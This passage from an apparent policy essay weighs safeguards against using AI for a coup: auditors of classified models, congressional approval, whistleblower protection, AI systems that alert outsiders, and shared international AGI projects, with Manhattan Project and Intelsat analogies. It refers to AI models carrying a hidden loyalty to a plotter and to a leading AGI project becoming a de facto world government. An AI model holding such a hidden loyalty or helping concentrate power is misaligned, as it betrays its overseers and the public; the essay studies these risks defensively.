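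An auditor of a classified programme would need security clearances, which executive agencies grant, and could check only the models it knew about. Buying military AI from several suppliers would limit the damage from anything the auditor missed, but it would help less if the suppliers all used the same laboratory's model to write their software.

### Approval by a legislature

Congress already has to approve spending, and it could require agencies to get its consent before using AI for certain work, such as aiming weapons or choosing whom to investigate. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether it should go further and approve each system individually. That would force officials to explain in advance what the system was for. A Congress controlled by the president's opponents would have a clear political motive to question those explanations.

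Requiring congressional approval would miss a system that an agency bought for one purpose and then used for another. It would also do little to constrain a president whose party controlled Congress and would approve whatever he asked for.

The Manhattan Project shows how little a legislature may know about a secret weapons programme that it pays for. Its leaders hid its cost from nearly every member of Congress. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. War Secretary Henry Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman learned only in April 1945, when he became president, that the plant made plutonium for atomic bombs. Modern intelligence committees know much more than Truman's did, but they still rely mostly on agencies to tell them which programmes exist.

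### Protection for staff who report abuse

A plot needs secrecy, so protecting the people who might expose it could stop it early. Most of the scandals that O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter mention became public because someone inside spoke up. Since January 2026 a California law has protected some staff at frontier laboratories who report catastrophic dangers. The law defines these as risks of mass casualties or very costly damage, so it might not cover reports of a hidden loyalty.

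Staff in secret government programmes have fewer options. Under a 1998 law, employees of American intelligence agencies can take an urgent complaint to Congress, but they must first go through an inspector general, whom the president can remove. In April 2020 President Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, who had told Congress about a complaint concerning Trump's dealings with Ukraine. An employee who goes to the press instead may be prosecuted.

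This safeguard also weakens as AI takes over the work, because fewer people are there to notice anything. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the systems themselves could alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. That could work if the alert reached outsiders before the plotter could switch it off. But an enemy could try to trigger false alarms, and no military will be keen to deploy a system that may send its secrets to someone else. Having the system directly alert a few members of both parties with security clearances might be an acceptable compromise.

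### Projects shared between governments

Several governments could also own a project together, so that no one leader could direct it alone. Forethought studied this in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as unfinished and doesn't plan to continue. One of its reasons for studying joint ownership is that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. Having a vote in that project would then matter a great deal to other countries. Another note, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English.

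Forethought's researchers have discussed Intelsat as a model. Governments set it up in 1964 to run communications satellites. It sold a commercial service and gave members votes according to how much they invested in it and used it. At first an American company, Comsat, held a majority of the votes. An AI version might therefore appeal to Washington, but as long as one member could outvote all the rest, the others could influence decisions but couldn't block them.

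The wartime agreement on atomic weapons formally gave Britain, the junior partner, more power. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and set up a joint committee that included a Canadian. The agreement was kept secret from most members of Congress. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear information. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted about the bomb's use.

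The American partner had the plants and nearly all the scientists, so it could break the promise with few consequences. A shared AI project would have the same problem if all its data centres were in one country, because that country's police could enter them even if the treaty prohibited it. Spreading the chips across several members would help, and so would splitting the key to the encrypted weights so that no single government could unlock them. A multinational project would still not stop one member from running a separate programme in secret.
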